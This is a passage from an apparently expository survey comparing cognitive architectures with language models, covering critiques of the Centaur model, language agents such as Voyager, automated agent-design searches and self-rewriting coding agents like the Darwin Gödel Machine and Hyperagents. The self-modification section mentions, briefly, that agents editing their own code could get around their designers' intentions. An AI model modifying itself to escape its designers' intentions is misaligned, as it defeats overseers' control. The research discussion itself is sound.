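The researchers then looked for similarities between Centaur and the brain. They used scans of 94 people doing the carpet task or an abstract version of it, and fitted a separate equation for each region of each person's brain to predict its activity from the numbers inside the model. Centaur's numbers gave better predictions than Llama's. In a second dataset, from five people reading sentences, the average improvement in the correlation was only 0.007 and was not statistically significant in any single layer.

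These results show that some information in the model is related to some information in the brain, but not that both process it in the same way. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the similarity could arise because the model and the participants receive the same task descriptions and have to give the same kinds of response. Its analysis of brain scans suggests that language models without Centaur's training can also match human brain activity well.

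### How a bad theory can predict well

A model can predict choices accurately while being completely wrong about why people make them. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a reversal task. One machine pays out on 80% of trials and the other on 20%, and they swap without warning halfway through. A model could ignore rewards and always assign a 95% probability to the participant's previous choice.

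Suppose a participant chooses left 55 times, realises that the machines have swapped, and chooses right for the remaining 45 trials. After the first trial, the model fails to predict only the switch. Its average score over those 99 trials is 0.08, which is excellent, even though the switch is the only thing the experiment was designed to study. Real choices are less regular, but the same problem arises whenever people often repeat their previous choice.

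The fault becomes obvious when the model plays by itself. With no human choices to copy, it usually repeats its own last choice and switches only by chance, whatever the machines pay. Generating a whole session is therefore a harder test than predicting the next choice, because a real person's choice no longer corrects the model after every trial.

Binz and colleagues had run some tests of this kind. In the horizon task, people choose between two machines and know whether they have one free choice left or six. Centaur earned an average of 54.12 points, close to the human average of 52.78, and explored uncertain options to a similar extent. Across different runs of the spaceship task, Centaur's mix of strategies was similar to people's. In another experiment, participants predicted the moves of either people or an artificial player. Like the human participants, Centaur predicted people much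 more accurately (64%) than the artificial player (35%).

Namazova and colleagues obtained worse results. In the reversal task, Centaur predicted choices better than Llama did, but when it played alone it responded weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched at all. Llama behaved more sensibly. The comparison data for this task came from a simple learning model, not from people, so the results show a gap between prediction and generation but do not directly measure how humanlike Centaur's behaviour was.

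The horizon task did use human data. People explore more when they have more choices left, because they have time to benefit from what they learn. Centaur did not reproduce this difference, even though the task was in its training data. The two teams measured different things, so this result need not contradict the one in *Nature*. A model can match people's total points and average tendency to explore even if its exploration does not change with the number of choices remaining. The task's designers wanted to measure that change, so the later test is more relevant to psychology.

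The third test was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data. Participants must work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and then notice when the rule changes. A specialised model predicted and generated human behaviour better than Centaur. Centaur made many more of the two usual errors, which are sticking to an old rule and losing track of a correct one.

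### Removing the task

Xie and Zhu conclude in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices. They separated information about the task from the record of earlier choices. Centaur still beat the specialised models when it had no information about the task, and it did poorly on other tasks when they removed the choice history. If Centaur predicted choices by working out how a person would approach a task, its predictions should have become much worse without the task information.

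Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran a more drastic version on the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. In one of them, participants learn which trees grow well in which of two gardens, pressing one key to plant a tree and another to reject it. Liu and Ding changed the text in three ways:

- They deleted the instructions but kept the description of each trial.
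- They deleted everything except the sequence of keys the participant had pressed.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time.

Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or replaced, and on two when it was given only the key presses. Liu and Ding inferred that it relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions.

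The instruction to answer J is the weakest part of this evidence. The text still contained the participant's real choices, which did not follow the instruction, so anyone predicting that person's next choice would soon learn to ignore it. A fairer test would let Centaur respond by itself, or compare it with people given the same instruction. The first change is also hard to interpret, because descriptions of rewards and choices often reveal the task.

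The result with only the key presses is much more telling, because on two tasks a model with no information about trees, gardens or rewards predicted people better than models built specifically for those tasks. Habits such as repeating or alternating must therefore explain a large part of the scores, and the specialised models must have captured those habits badly. But Centaur scored significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it was using some information about the tasks. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said that the findings did not refute the wider research programme but did "shift the burden of proof".

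### A participant without human limits

O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that critics found Centaur could recall far more digits than people, who can usually repeat back only about seven, and could respond at superhuman speed. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at Bristol, was among those who tested it. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, his group argues that the model lacks the most basic constraints on human cognition and therefore behaves in "wildly implausible" ways when experimenters make simple changes or give it absurd instructions.

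Centaur's design explains the digit result. Its input includes the whole session, and nothing in its architecture makes earlier items fade. It can learn human forgetting from examples, but its design doesn't produce that forgetting outside the range of those examples. In ACT-R, by contrast, activation decays for every item in every task.

The critique also says Binz's team did not put Centaur through severe tests, meaning tests of the particular effects psychologists use to choose between theories. Good average scores over millions of choices do not show whether the model reproduces those effects. The results from the horizon task support this objection.

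Da Pelo and colleagues asked whether Centaur needed its special training to succeed. They gave five other language models background information about the spaceship task, and the models predicted human choices about as well as Centaur did. In some cases the difference was not statistically significant. So, as in the AMBR contest, a good fit could not show which mechanism people use.

The argument is sound, but the experiment adds limited support. It used only 300 human decisions, as many as one person made in the brain-scanning study, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Da Pelo and colleagues also estimated each model's probabilities from 150 answers, generated at a setting meant to make the model give its most likely answer every time. A model that assigns left a 60% probability might answer left in nearly all 150 cases, so the frequency of its answers is a poor estimate of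 that probability.

They propose a scale for judging models that gives half the marks for using mechanisms from accepted theories of cognition, a quarter for breadth and a quarter for matching human performance. A system that behaved exactly like a person but used none of these mechanisms would get only about half marks. The scale avoids judging models by behaviour alone, but it would also penalise a model with a new and correct mechanism for disagreeing with existing theories.

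### What the builders say it is for

Binz accepted much of the point about explanation from the start. When the paper appeared, the psychologist Gary Lupyan told The New York Times (2025) that the goal was understanding, not prediction. Binz agreed that Centaur did not yet provide a new theory, "at least not out of the box", but said he hoped it would serve as a benchmark for theories. The *Nature* paper also leaves turning the model into a unified theory to future research. Centaur's developers did not respond when Live Science asked about Liu and Ding's findings.

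Their more substantial answer to the critics is an example of how an opaque model can help psychologists find a readable one. In the experiment they chose, people decided between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. The language model DeepSeek-R1 examined the data and proposed that people count the good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers turned this into a formula. On a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, the formula scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.

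They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well but the formula did not. In these cases, people picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Replacing the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two strategies improved the score to 71.7. The final formula, which anyone can read, predicted the choices as well as Centaur did.

They interpreted this as evidence that people combine two simple strategies instead of weighing up all the experts' ratings, but the averaged formula also weighs up all the ratings. If σ is the share given to the strategy that favours the most reliable expert, the four weights are 1, 1 − 0.5σ, 1 − 0.75σ and 1 − 0.875σ. The original study had tested a weighted sum with fixed weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so the new formula is the same kind of rule with more flexible weights. Centaur helped the team find a better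 equation, but they could not tell from its predictions whether people mix two strategies or use one.

The clearest successor to this work so far is *Psych-201*, a collaborative extension of the Psych-101 dataset. It has about 208,000 participants and 26 million responses, according to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*. A study based on it found that the training that turns raw language models into helpful assistants makes them worse at imitating people, and that the effect grows with each generation. A better chatbot may therefore not be a better starting point for the next Centaur. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) refers to "recent iterations" of Centaur and describes the data such models generate as often hard to distinguish from human behaviour, but Namazova and colleagues' results are a reason to check that separately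 for each experiment.

### The same task in ACT-R

A modeller could give ACT-R the reversal task with two rules, one that presses the left button and one that presses the right. ACT-R's ordinary learning equation would adjust the utility of each rule after every reward. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the result arrives immediately, and the learning rate is 0.2. Before the machines swap, the left rule might have a utility of about 0.8 and the right rule 0.2. After the swap, the left rule's utility would fall below the right rule's after seven losses in a row. An occasional win would delay the change, while random variation would sometimes make the model try the other button sooner.

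This model explains why people keep choosing the old machine for a while. They rely on a running average of past rewards, which changes slowly. A psychologist can also test the model's other predictions, such as a weaker effect when rewards are delayed. The model predicts response times in milliseconds as well as choices. If it fails, the researcher can inspect the rules and learning rate to find out why.

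Centaur would probably predict the next choice better than an ACT-R model. Binz and colleagues compared it with a learning model whose central equation has the same form as ACT-R's, and Centaur's predictions were usually more accurate. But they come without an explanation. To find one, a researcher has to search through billions of numbers or, as in the product experiment, build a second model. Rosenbloom treats Centaur as a kind of supermodel, like Salvucci's, but considers this lack of readable principles one of its main shortcomings.

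The two approaches also need human work at different stages. Each time the task changes, someone using ACT-R has to write the rules and decide how much a win is worth, and a different rule, such as switching after two losses, might fit just as well. A researcher using Centaur only has to describe the new experiment in English, but the team had already transcribed 160 experiments by hand, and Meta had already trained Llama on an enormous amount of text.

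Roberts and Pashler's objection to theories that can fit almost anything also applies to Centaur. Testing the model on new participants guards against it having merely memorised the choices of those it was trained on, but does not show what behaviour it rules out. If the people in Psych-101 had consistently preferred the machine that paid less, the same training would probably have produced a model that predicted that preference.

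## Language agents and the automated search for agent designs

A language agent places a language model inside a program with tools, a memory and a control loop so that the agent can work through a task with many steps, whereas Centaur only predicts what a person will choose next. The model has already learned a great deal from text, so nobody has to write thousands of rules before the agent can act. People still have to design the program around the model, and they face many of the same choices as the builders of Soar, ACT-R and LIDA. Some researchers now use language models to do that design work too.

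### One task from start to finish

Voyager, an agent from 2023, plays the video game Minecraft, in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. Voyager does not see the screen. It receives descriptions of the game as text, and it acts by running short programs that send commands to the game. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* outlines its cycle, which might run like this as night falls:

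1. Voyager has no current goal, so the control program describes the situation to the language model and asks for one. The model proposes fighting a zombie.
2. The control program searches a library of skills, which are programs that have worked before, and finds one for making a stone sword.
3. The model writes a new program that makes a sword if the agent has none, then attacks.
4. The game runs the program and reports that the agent had too little stone to make the sword.
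5. The control program passes this report to the model, which judges that the task is unfinished and rewrites the program to collect stone first.
6. The new version works. The control program saves it in the library and asks the model for another goal.

The model generates proposals, and the control program determines when to request them and how to use them. Because the model retains nothing between requests, the control program must store any information needed later and include it in the next prompt, the text the model receives. Saving skills also lets an agent learn during use without changing the model. Voyager, which saves skills in a library, explored more of Minecraft than agents without one.

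In a language agent, the control program, the tools and the layout of memory are architecture, while the model's parameters and the saved skills are content. The standing instructions in the prompts are harder to classify because they stay the same from task to task, like an architecture, but also specify what the model should do, which is a role of knowledge.

### Soar's vocabulary for new agents

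By 2023 each group that built such agents had its own names for the agents' parts, which made the agents hard to compare. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* proposed a common description, CoALA, based largely on Soar. It starts from an analogy between language models and production rules. The earliest production rules rewrote strings of symbols, for example by replacing XYZ with XWZ. A language model also transforms a string, since it takes a text X and produces X followed by a continuation Y, with a probability assigned to each possible Y. It therefore resembles a vast collection of production rules that nobody had to write, in which each rule fires with some probability.

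Rules of this kind specify what could come next, but something else has to control the sequence. Newell's generation added a decision procedure to production rules, and CoALA adds one to language models. The analogy is limited because chunking depends on Soar's record of which rules fired, and nobody can read off the "rule" that led a language model to its answer.

CoALA divides an agent's memory much as Soar does, into working memory and separate long-term stores for events, facts and skills. An agent can act on the outside world or act internally, by retrieving from long-term memory, reasoning about what is in working memory, or writing to long-term memory. In each cycle it proposes possible actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out. The table describes five early agents in these terms.

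| Agent | Setting | What it can add to long-term memory | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan | Kitchen robot | Nothing | Scores each of 551 fixed skills |
| ReAct | Websites, Wikipedia, text games | Nothing | Reasons, then proposes one action |
| Voyager | Minecraft | Skills | Reasons, then proposes one program |
| Generative Agents | Characters in a simulated world | Events and reflections on them | Makes a plan for the day and adjusts it |
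| Tree of Thoughts | Puzzles | Nothing | Proposes several steps, evaluates them and can go back |

Most early language agents proposed a single action and took it. A Soar agent reaches an impasse and deliberates further when candidate actions tie. An agent with only one candidate never reaches this kind of impasse, even when its choice is little better than a guess.

Designers can also use the scheme as a checklist. A shopping assistant, for example, should be able to add to its records of customers but only read the stock list and its own code. CoALA treats changes to an agent's own code as the riskiest kind of learning, because they can introduce faults or let the agent get around its designers' intentions. The 2023 paper cites no example of a language agent that changed its own procedures for learning or making decisions. CoALA is a way of describing agents, though, and the paper reports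 no experiment in which agents designed with it did better than others.

Most language agents either follow steps in an order fixed by a programmer or reflect only after something has gone wrong. *Simulating Human Cognition* (Su, 2026) proposes a scheduler that runs at regular intervals and chooses whether the agent should plan, criticise its work or recall something. The scheduler learns from records of past activity which choice suits which situation. Su considers ACT-R and Soar too rigid because they rely on fixed rules. This is only partly fair, since both can learn new rules and only their basic cycle stays the same. Su's design also keeps a small fixed loop for thinking, acting, receiving feedback and learning, which is an architecture in Laird and Langley's sense.

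### What has been rebuilt, and where it came from

Parts called "memory" or "reflection" can work quite differently in different systems. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, therefore compared mechanisms instead of labels. They looked for mechanisms from ten older architectures, including Soar, ACT-R and LIDA, in eight general frameworks for building agents and forty-two specialised systems. Their comparison covers work available by 26 July 2026.

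Fan and Lan treat a mechanism's origin separately from its depth. They count a mechanism as a documented inheritance only if the modern source names the older architecture and connects the mechanism to it. They use "structural convergence" for a similar structure with no evidence of borrowing. Other systems solve the same problem with a different internal organisation, also without any stated borrowing. Depth is scored from 0 to 4. A system scores 0 if it shares only an idea or a label, 2 if it stores the right kind of information, 3 if some event automatically triggers the mechanism, and 4 if the results change how the mechanism works in future.

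The two scales are separate because a paper can cite Soar but implement little of it, or rebuild much of one of its mechanisms without mentioning it. None of the specialised systems that Fan and Lan matched to ACT-R, Soar or LIDA counted as a documented inheritance. Among all ten architectures, the only ones that did came from the belief–desire–intention tradition, in which an agent commits to a plan until certain conditions release it. But the lack of a citation is weak evidence of independence, since an engineer may have learned about working memory from a textbook and used the idea without citing it.

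**ACT-R's memory.** Several new systems learn to manage an agent's memory. Memory-R1 uses reinforcement learning to train a model to add, update or delete stored items, or leave them alone. CURATOR estimates how helpful an item is, subtracts the harm it might do and accounts for the storage it needs. Both reach depth 4. No system in the review has a single law that connects how available an item is, how long it takes to retrieve and how useful the resulting action will be. Psychologists want that connection because it predicts human response times. Its value to engineers is less obvious, since a computer can often look up a rarely used item as quickly as a familiar one. Fan and Lan suggest that such a law could help an agent decide which items to include in its limited prompt space.

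When Soar reaches an impasse, it diagnoses the problem, works on it in a protected place, and learns from the result. Three language-agent systems each do part of this, but none combines all three steps. PALADIN identifies the type of error when a tool fails and chooses a recovery to match. Shepherd can return to an earlier point in a task and try a different branch without losing the original record. Reflexion has a language model reflect on a failed attempt and stores the lesson for next time.

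*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* quotes one of Reflexion's lessons, "there is no dishwasher in kitchen", which shows what the missing combination might add. The lesson helps the agent in that kitchen but could mislead it in another. Chunking would tie the lesson to the facts behind it, but a language model leaves no record of those facts.

**LIDA's workspace.** Many agent frameworks let their parts exchange messages, but Fan and Lan count this as a global workspace only if information competes for limited room and the system broadcasts the winner. Global Workspace Agents meets these conditions. DyLAN learns from experience which agents should join a team, so its competition improves with practice, but the competitors are agents instead of pieces of information. The review found no system that learns which information should win the competition.

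One coder assigned all these scores, so nobody knows how often a second coder would have agreed. Fan and Lan call the scores provisional and have prepared materials for independent scoring of the higher ones. They don't claim that the missing parts would improve performance. They describe experiments that could test this by changing only the new mechanism and keeping the model, tools and budget the same, but they have not run them.

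Each gap also depends on how thoroughly they searched. Their search terms included "global workspace" and "broadcast", which favours developers who use the old vocabulary. They started with six gaps but dropped one after finding that GraSP, an agent that selects and combines skills, already filled it. GraSP checks each step, tries a limited repair if the step fails, and returns to general planning if the repair fails.

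### A language model designs an agent

In NL2GenSym, language models wrote rules for Soar but did not change its decision cycle. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) asked a language model to write the control program itself. They called the field ADAS, after the paper's title, and their method Meta Agent Search. The method represents each agent as a Python function that takes a question and returns an answer. A framework of under 100 lines provides basic operations, such as prompting a model. The search can vary the prompts, the number and order of model calls, the role given to each call, and how the agent combines the answers. It cannot change the model that answers the questions.

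The search repeats a short loop:

1. It starts an archive with several well-known agents designed by people, together with their scores.
2. A language model, the "meta agent", reads the archive, describes an idea for a new agent and writes the code. It then reviews its design twice to check that it is new.
3. The program runs the new agent on a set of practice questions and calculates its score. If the code fails, the meta agent has up to five chances to correct it.
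4. The new agent and its score go into the archive, and the loop begins again.

Hu and colleagues ran this loop 30 times for each of four subjects. GPT-4 designed the agents and GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, answered the questions. Both models are now far behind the best available. The table gives scores out of 100 on questions the search had not used.

| Subject | Best agent designed by people | Agent found by the search |
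|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 65.8 | 79.4 |
| School mathematics in several languages | 39.0 | 53.4 |
| General knowledge in many subjects | 65.9 | 69.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 31.6 | 34.6 |

The margin of error was about 1 point for reading and 3 points for the others, so only the first two gains are clearly larger than chance would explain. Hu and colleagues suggest that a better design prevents careless mistakes but cannot supply scientific knowledge that the model lacks. A search in one of these subjects cost about $300, mostly for running the candidate agents.

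Some designs also worked on other tasks. The best agents from the mathematics search scored up to 69.5 on a different mathematics test, compared with 43.6 for the best agent designed by people. They scored up to 71.9 on reading, which was better than the human designs but worse than an agent the search had designed for reading. They had no clear advantage on general knowledge.

A separate search, which cost about $500, used ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out how one coloured grid turns into another. The best agent prompts the model for five solutions, then for general comments on each and reviews from an "efficiency expert", a "readability expert" and a "simplicity expert". It revises each solution three times and makes a final choice. This takes up to 41 model calls per puzzle. The simplest human design makes one call, and another generates five answers and combines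 them. The search scored agents on correct answers, regardless of how many calls they made, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from a better arrangement and how much from the additional calls.

### Does the search learn from its own history?

Hu and colleagues describe the archive as a set of stepping stones. In the ARC search, for instance, the best agent combined ideas about feedback that had first appeared in three separate agents. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) tested whether the archive helps by comparing three versions of the search. The first showed the meta agent every earlier design, as in the original method. The second showed it only the seven starting agents and none of the designs it had produced since. The third showed it the seven best agents found so far.

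The search that used the full archive did worst. Averaged over the same four subjects, its best agents scored 52.2 on new questions, compared with 55.9 for the search that did not use its own earlier designs and 55.2 for the one that used the best seven. Each search was run only three times, and some results varied widely. Still, Hu and colleagues had found something similar in mathematics, where a search that began with an empty archive scored 67.5 instead of 53.4. A long list of earlier designs may limit the meta agent by keeping its new designs close to the ones it has read.

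El and colleagues also compared the cost per correct answer. The agents they generated cost more to run than the starting agents, and the search added to that cost. On two of the four tests, the best generated agent became the cheaper source of correct answers after about 15,000 questions, but on the other two it never did.

*AFlow* (2024) organises its history more carefully, in a tree of workflows where each branch is a change to an earlier design. A language model proposes the changes, the program runs each resulting workflow to score it, and the tree records which changes helped. Another team tried the method and reported in *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) that a 20-round search cost about $44. *HierFlow* (2026) searches on two levels. The upper level divides a task into subtasks, and the lower level looks for code that can carry out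 each one.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

In all these searches, the designer stays the same while its designs improve. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a theoretical alternative, the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change would be an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests.

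Their system begins with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent studies records of its attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The system first gives the copy ten tasks to check that it can still edit code, then tests it on more. Lower-scoring agents stay in the archive because a change that doesn't help at first can make a later improvement possible. The best agent's line of descent included two drops in performance.

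On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These gains came from the agents learning to view selected lines of a file, replace a short piece of text without rewriting the whole file, and make several attempts, from which a model chose the best. When the original agent made all the modifications, as in ADAS, progress soon slowed. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

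The transfer results are stronger evidence than the scores. Zhang and colleagues ran the SWE-bench search with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then switched the agents to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the new model, the original agent solved 19% of the tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The stronger model barely helped without the better tools. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also solved 28.9% of Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker, raising the SWE-bench score from 20% to 24.5%.

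A search that tests many agents on a small sample of tasks and keeps the highest scorer will tend to overrate that agent. Zhang and colleagues reported that the best Polyglot agent solved 38% of the 50 tasks used in the search but only 30.7% of the full set. The difference is a reason for caution about searches that report only scores on the tasks used in the search.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two later variations. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by the success of all its descendants, because an agent with an ordinary score may be good at producing better ones. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that an agent found this way solved 57% of a smaller version of SWE-bench when running on GPT-5, matching the best human designs. The other variation, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its own tools while working on a task. Fan and Lan list the ability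 to diagnose a problem and change methods partway through a task among the missing mechanisms. Live-SWE-Agent, which is not one of the forty-two systems they cover, seems to have at least part of that ability.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) observes that earlier work on methods of this type focused more on choosing which agent in the archive to develop next than on how to improve the agents. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed piece of code turns the records of past attempts into an instruction for the next change. The arrangement also relies on the fact that an agent that gets better at programming gets better at reprogramming itself, which would not be true of a skill such as writing poetry.

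Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, combined the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements in one program, all of which the agent can edit. Their system did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot. It also improved at reviewing research papers and at designing rewards for training robots, where the earlier system struggled unless people adapted it. It gave itself a lasting memory and a way to track its performance. After developing on the paper and robot tasks, the improving part produced good agents for grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. When the researchers separated the two parts, they found nearly all of this benefit came from the improving part.

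CoALA could not find an example of this kind of agent in 2023. However, the underlying language models and the tests stayed fixed, as did the rule for selecting parents in the main experiments. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not yet show unlimited or self-accelerating improvement.

In *Evolving Cognitive Architectures*, Serov (2026) uses "evolving" in another sense. Serov wants a single agent to develop as a child does, from a small "functional core" that contains no knowledge of the world. Serov objects that the designers of existing architectures choose in advance the symbols or categories into which an agent divides its experience, which limits what it can discover. Serov considers language models unpromising for the same reason, because they start from a human vocabulary.

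The proposal resembles Sloman's view that a theory of the mind has to explain how an architecture grows. But it gives up the main advantage of the searches described above, which is that a language model's knowledge of programming makes the changes it proposes far more likely to work than random ones.

### Better scores or knowledge of trade-offs?

Sloman's objection to simulated evolution, that nobody learns why the result works, is weaker here because these searches produce readable programs, and the Darwin Gödel Machine records each agent's ancestry.

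Language agents are also easier to compare than Soar and ACT-R, which cannot share content. Two language agents can use the same model, so most of their content is identical and a difference in performance is more likely to come from the design. The match is imperfect because the search also rewrites the prompts, which can carry knowledge.

At least one finding looks like a trade-off. The ARC agent with the three experts was the best design for GPT-3.5, scoring 13.7. With the stronger Claude Sonnet it scored 38.7, slightly below the 39.3 of a simple human design in which the model criticises and corrects its own answer. Another agent from the search, with simpler feedback and more rounds of revision, reached 48.3. Hu and colleagues infer that GPT-3.5 is poor at judging its own answers and needs elaborate feedback, while better models benefit more from more revision. If so, the best design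 depends on the abilities of the model inside it, much as Sloman expected designs to suit some requirements and not others.

However, the researchers arrived at that explanation by moving the agents to other models and comparing the results, not from the search itself. A search that ranks agents by one score will discard a design that is slightly less accurate but ten times cheaper, without recording the trade-off. The winning design usually differs from the others in several ways, so the score does not show which difference mattered. El and colleagues also found that agents from a single search tended to answer the same questions correctly, which suggests that the search had explored only a small region of the possible designs.

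The search added memory without being told to, but this does not establish that memory is useful. The language model that writes the code has probably learned from a great deal of text about agents with memories, so it may be repeating a popular idea. Bryson drew a similar inference from the history of robots, but the problem of influence is worse here than it was for the human designers in that history.

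The method Hawes and colleagues used on their robot could turn these archives into better evidence. A researcher could remove one part of a winning agent at a time, such as the readability expert, and run each version with several models on several kinds of task. The main experiments on the Darwin Gödel Machine removed parts of the search, such as the archive, rather than parts of the agents it found. Hu and colleagues suggest searching for several goals at once, such as accuracy, cost, speed and reliability. Such a search would keep a range of designs, each better than the others in some respect, which is close to the consumer report Sloman wanted.

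## Generality: designed structure compared with learning at scale

Researchers use the word "general" for three properties that need not occur together. An architecture may have a wide range of mechanisms, such as separate memories for facts and events and several ways of learning. A finished system may perform a wide range of tasks. A system may also be called general because it can learn an unfamiliar task from little experience. A Soar agent that can only fly fighter aircraft has many mechanisms but performs few tasks. A chatbot can answer questions about law, cookery and chemistry even if it has few mechanisms.

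General intelligence, in the sense of performing many tasks and learning new ones, does not strictly require a long list of mechanisms. Such mechanisms matter only if they help a system perform many tasks or learn quickly, as the builders of Soar, ACT-R and LIDA expected they would.

### More mechanisms or more tasks

In his 2025 comparison, Rosenbloom defines an architecture's "power" as the range of capabilities it can exhibit, such as planning, learning and using language, and a system's power as the range of problems it can handle. Cognitive architectures do better on the first measure because they typically have richer memories, more learning mechanisms and more ways of reasoning about their own reasoning. Generative systems, mainly large language models, have what he calls a "huge power advantage" on the second because they learn from so much data.

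Rosenbloom helped to create Soar and Sigma, and his comparison favours such architectures on mechanisms, which their builders worked hardest to provide. He counts neither mechanisms nor tasks, so readers have to trust his judgement of both. But he concedes that generative architectures have the advantage in tasks, and says they may have fewer mechanisms only because they are young. He also admires theories that get a great deal out of very little, which was his aim with Sigma. By that standard, a long list of mechanisms could be a weakness. He thinks it is too early to say which kind of architecture better meets that standard, since nobody knows how much of a language model's ability comes from its architecture rather than its learned content.

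Rosenbloom identifies learning during use and slow, deliberate reasoning as the two main gaps in generative architectures. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called such reasoning System 2 and quick responses System 1. Soar does both, responding quickly until it reaches an impasse and only then deliberating. Rosenbloom acknowledges that developers have added limited forms of deliberation by training models on human ratings of their answers and by prompting them to write out their steps. Both gaps have narrowed since he wrote in October 2025.

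### Fifty problems in physics

To test breadth, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists from many areas of theoretical physics for unpublished problems with answers that were easy to check but hard to guess. The 50 problems in *TheoPhysEval* range from fluid flow and biological physics to quantum matter and gravitation. A leading expert in the relevant area could typically solve one in about a day or less, but experts in neighbouring areas would take considerably longer.

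One problem concerns a black string, a stretched-out relative of a black hole, in four-dimensional spacetime. The solver must find a paper on the five-dimensional version, adapt its equations, and solve them numerically, taking care near the points where they break down. A researcher who co-wrote that paper needed about a day to solve the problem. Two of the weaker AI agents used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them.

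With access to the web, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of less than $3 each. It solved 46 without access. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 both with and without the web, and the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 with it and 25 without. The organisers initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions. They doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems.

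Many contributors made their problems by changing some details of a calculation they had recently published. The results therefore show that the best agents can accurately adapt known techniques across a whole science, but they provide little evidence about whether the agents can be original. Removing web access had only a small effect, which also suggests that the models have memorised much of the research literature. This supports Rosenbloom's view that the models' breadth comes largely from content.

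Before a physicist can calculate a definite answer, someone has to develop a theory, ask a worthwhile question about it and turn that question into a calculation. Chandra and colleagues note that agents have solved major open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem, but have not yet produced a comparable breakthrough in theoretical physics. In their experience, agents are poor at replacing a problem that proves too hard with a simpler one that is just as interesting. When asked to suggest new problems, agents focus on details that a physicist might find dull. The researchers have not measured this and accept that other people's experiences may differ.

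*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. When the team had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Those results came out in July 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra, so they may understate what the newest agents can do. The team plans to repeat the test with better models.

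If the gap is real, a system can cover every university subject and still do only part of the work in each. The ability missing in the physics case, noticing that a problem is unsolvable and switching to another, is one of the jobs Sloman gave to meta-management, his top layer of control. More training might produce the same ability without a programmer having to build such a layer.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

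The physics problems test what a system can do with knowledge it already has. ARC-AGI-3, a collection of turn-based games, tests how well a system learns something new. The games come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the test measures how many actions a player takes as well as whether the player finishes. About 500 members of the public played the games to set a human baseline, and people can solve every game.

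Scores rose quickly in 2026. According to ARC Prize's results table, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. In November, GPT-6.2 scored 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. Many smaller models still fail almost completely. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on the original ARC puzzles, which use coloured grids, but only 2.55% on the games. A model can therefore be good at inferring rules from examples on a page and still be poor at discovering them by acting.

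GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI systems even after the systems could finish the games.

This comparison counts only experience inside the game. Astra started with knowledge from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, though people also bring years of experience with objects and games. The result therefore shows that a system with enormous prior knowledge can learn a small new world very efficiently, but it is not evidence that the original training was efficient. Rosenbloom suggests that language models may need so many training examples partly to make up for an inability to work through large numbers of combinations internally. The result also comes from closed worlds in which the same action always has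 the same effect, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached general intelligence.

### Deliberation and learning during use

ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the game. One kept only the notes the model wrote between requests. The other also kept the model's hidden reasoning and condensed long conversations. The table gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort.

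| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
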